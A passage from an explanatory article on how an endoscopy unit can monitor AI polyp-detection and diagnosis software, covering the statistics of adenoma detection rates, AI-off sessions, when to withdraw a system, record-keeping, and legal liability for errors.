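For CADx, the unit can calculate the correction and retention rates from the cases where the endoscopist and the software disagree. Suppose the unit sees 1,000 tiny polyps a year and the endoscopists disagree with the software on 225 of them. If the endoscopist was right and the software wrong in 60 of those, a retention rate of 70% has a margin of about plus or minus 12 points. That is precise enough for the unit as a whole but useless for judging one person. Once the unit adopts diagnose-and-leave, it should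 also remove a random sample of the polyps that the endoscopist and the software both classify as harmless, perhaps one in ten, and send them to pathology to check for shared errors.

A unit learns more about false boxes by tracking its own rate over time than by comparing that rate with the manufacturer's figure. At the rate Luo and colleagues measured, ten recorded seven-minute withdrawals would contain about 190 false boxes, enough to notice if the rate doubled.

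Several of the bodies whose positions El‐Sayed and colleagues tabulate are concerned about software updates. The American Gastroenterological Association notes that updates may affect clinical outcomes in unclear ways, and the *BMJ* panel notes that developers may be able to modify their algorithms without a formal reassessment. The World Endoscopy Organization wants modifications documented and performance monitored for drift, a gradual change in accuracy. A unit could keep a fixed set of recorded clips, say 200 with polyps and 200 without, and run them through each new version if the supplier allows it. Since the clips stay the same, any difference in the results must come from the software or its settings.

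### How many examinations it takes

ADR is a percentage of a limited number of patients, so it moves up and down by chance. If the true value is 28%, the 95% margin of error depends on the number of examinations as follows:

| Examinations | Margin either way |
|---|---|
| 50 | 12.4 points |
| 100 | 8.8 points |
| 200 | 6.2 points |
| 400 | 4.4 points |
| 800 | 3.1 points |

An endoscopist whose true ADR is 28% could easily record anything from 22% to 34% over 200 examinations, so a single year at 22% is poor evidence that she has lost skill.

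Comparing two periods takes more examinations still, because both figures are uncertain. The number needed in each period is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two ADRs, and 7.85 is the factor for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the formula gives about 820 examinations per period. Budzyń and colleagues had slightly too few, with 795 and 648. Detecting a fall of three points would take about 3,400 examinations per period, and detecting a fall of ten points would take about 280.

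Suppose an endoscopist does 200 colonoscopies a year and, after adoption, does half of them without the software. She would need about four years to collect 820 examinations before adoption and another eight to collect 820 unaided ones afterwards. A unit with ten such endoscopists would need about five months before adoption and ten months after it. The unit can detect a change that its members could not detect from their own figures alone.

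Checking individual endoscopists too frequently produces false alarms. If a unit checks 15 endoscopists every quarter and flags anyone whose ADR is below the lower end of the 95% range, it will flag one or two a year even if nobody has changed. A flag is a reason to look at withdrawal times, patient mix and a few recordings before talking about lost skill.

The CUSUM chart from the Japanese study is a convenient way to monitor ADR. With a target of 28%, an examination that finds an adenoma adds 0.72 to the score and one that doesn't subtracts 0.28. An endoscopist who is on target averages a score of about zero, while one whose ADR has dropped to 22% loses about 6 points per 100 examinations. Chance alone can move the score by 9 points over 100 examinations, so a drop of 6 is weak evidence of a decline. After 400 examinations, the expected drop is 24 points, which is more than the roughly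 18 that chance alone can produce.

### Planned sessions without the software

In separate letters in the same exchange, Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, in routine work or simulation, and Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend regular AI-off sessions for trainees. Nobody has shown that such sessions preserve skill, and Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The Polish endoscopists did nearly half of their examinations with the software off, and their unaided ADR still fell. If that was deskilling, regular unaided practice did not prevent it.

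The better argument for AI-off sessions is that a unit can't measure its unaided adenoma detection rate (ADR) without them. The unit should fix the dates in advance, as the Polish centres did, so that nobody can choose easy patients for the unaided lists. A unit that does 2,000 colonoscopies a year and turns the software off for one list in five gets 400 unaided examinations, which gives its unaided ADR a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

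If the software helps find an adenoma in five more patients per hundred, as in the veterans' hospitals, doing some colonoscopies without it would leave about 20 patients a year with an adenoma that it would have helped find. Most of these adenomas would probably be tiny, and expert panels disagree about whether finding them helps patients. A unit that is uneasy about this could have a nurse watch the software's boxes on a second screen and speak up only when the endoscopist has moved past a marked polyp. The patient would keep most of the benefit, though the endoscopist might search harder because she knows someone is checking.

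### When to withdraw a system

Mori and colleagues don't define the unwanted consequences that might lead a unit to withdraw a system, or give a threshold for withdrawal. For CADe, the decision depends mainly on two comparisons with the pre-adoption ADR.

| | Unaided ADR steady | Unaided ADR lower |
|---|---|---|
| **ADR with the software higher** | Keep it | Keep it, look for the cause and prepare for breakdowns |
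| **ADR with the software no higher** | Hard to justify the cost | Withdraw it |

Taken at face value, the Polish centres' figures would put them in the bottom right-hand corner. Before acting on such a result, a unit should correct for age, check withdrawal times, and have enough examinations to rule out chance. It should not wait that long after a fault, or after an update that does clearly worse on the fixed clips, when it can return to the earlier version or switch the software off the same day. A milder option with CADx, on systems that allow it, is to hide the labels and keep the boxes.

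Removing the software can do harm. If the Polish endoscopists had come to depend on it, taking it away would at first have lowered ADR from 25.3% to 22.4% on the days when it had been running. A unit in that position might ask endoscopists to withdraw the colonoscope more slowly for a while, or put a second observer in the room. Mori and colleagues suggest that a washout period without AI might be needed to judge how AI affects endoscopists' ability, but nobody has established how long that period should last.

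### What to write down

The positions that El‐Sayed and colleagues tabulate include no rule on what an endoscopist should record when she follows or overrules the software. For CADx, she can keep a shorter version of the record used in the pilot, with a picture of the polyp and, if she overruled the label, her reason. One line is enough, for example: "3 mm rectal polyp. Own diagnosis hyperplastic, high confidence. CADx 'adenoma', stable. Removed, sent to pathology." She should write the same kind of line when she agrees with the software, because a unit that records only disagreements can't calculate how often the software is right. She should also note her reason at the time, since one added only after a complaint is unlikely to convince anyone.

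The endoscopist needs to record a false detection box only if it stayed in place after she had washed and inspected the spot and she then decided to ignore it.

Patients should know about the software as well. In the British-led review *Artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Olabintan, Fearnley and colleagues (2025) say that endoscopists should at least be able to explain to patients how and why CADe and CADx are used in the procedure, including the risks and the variation in performance.

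### Who answers for an error

Suppose an endoscopist leaves a polyp in the sigmoid colon because the software labelled it "non-adenoma", but it is an adenoma and later becomes a cancer. According to Olabintan and colleagues, in current practice she is responsible for that decision, even though the software informed it. The Japanese endoscopy society agrees, reasoning that AI only supports the decision.

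El‐Sayed and colleagues give disregarding a correct CADx output as an example of improper use, so an endoscopist could be criticised for overruling a correct label as well as for following a wrong one. This is likely to lead endoscopists to remove any polyp that either they or the software classifies as an adenoma. Removal is usually the safer choice for a single tiny polyp, but doing so routinely would cancel much of the saving expected from CADx.

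Responsibility for an error can shift when the algorithm is at fault. El‐Sayed and colleagues distinguish improper use from a faulty algorithm, such as one that consistently misclassifies adenomas because its developers trained it on poor data. A hospital's monitoring records could help to establish whether an error was a single misjudgement or one of many that followed a particular update. They could also reflect badly on a hospital that had seen the pattern and done nothing.

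The legal setting differs between the EU, Britain and the United States:

- **EU.** The AI Act spreads duties across the life of a system, including governance, human oversight and monitoring after sale. Compensation is a separate matter and varies by country. Sweden, for instance, can compensate a patient without establishing that any individual was at fault.
- **UK.** The system is based on fault, so the patient has to attribute liability to a specific party, which has historically been the clinician. Olabintan and colleagues argue that responsibility should be shared among clinicians, hospitals, developers and regulators, but that is a proposal.
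- **US.** The system is also based on fault. Clinicians must in addition make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce bias from algorithms, according to El‐Sayed and colleagues, even when they can't see how the system works.

These accounts come from reviews by clinicians and academics, so they reflect current thinking but don't replace legal advice. The American Gastroenterological Association wants clearer legal frameworks for harm related to AI, and the World Endoscopy Organization wants guidance from societies and lawyers on new uses. The World Endoscopy Organization also advises using AI as intended, which endoscopists can do now. An endoscopist who treats a detection box as a diagnosis, or relies on the software's label for a type of patient excluded by the product's instructions, will find it harder to blame the manufacturer.

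More automation would probably shift responsibility towards manufacturers and hospitals. El‐Sayed and colleagues place CADe at level 1 and CADx at level 2 on a 0-to-5 scale of automation borrowed from self-driving cars. They suggest that if software could approve a normal capsule endoscopy without a doctor looking at it, its maker might need to take on more of the liability, perhaps with its own malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has supported this approach, and El‐Sayed and colleagues cite the maker of an autonomous diabetic eye screening system as an example.
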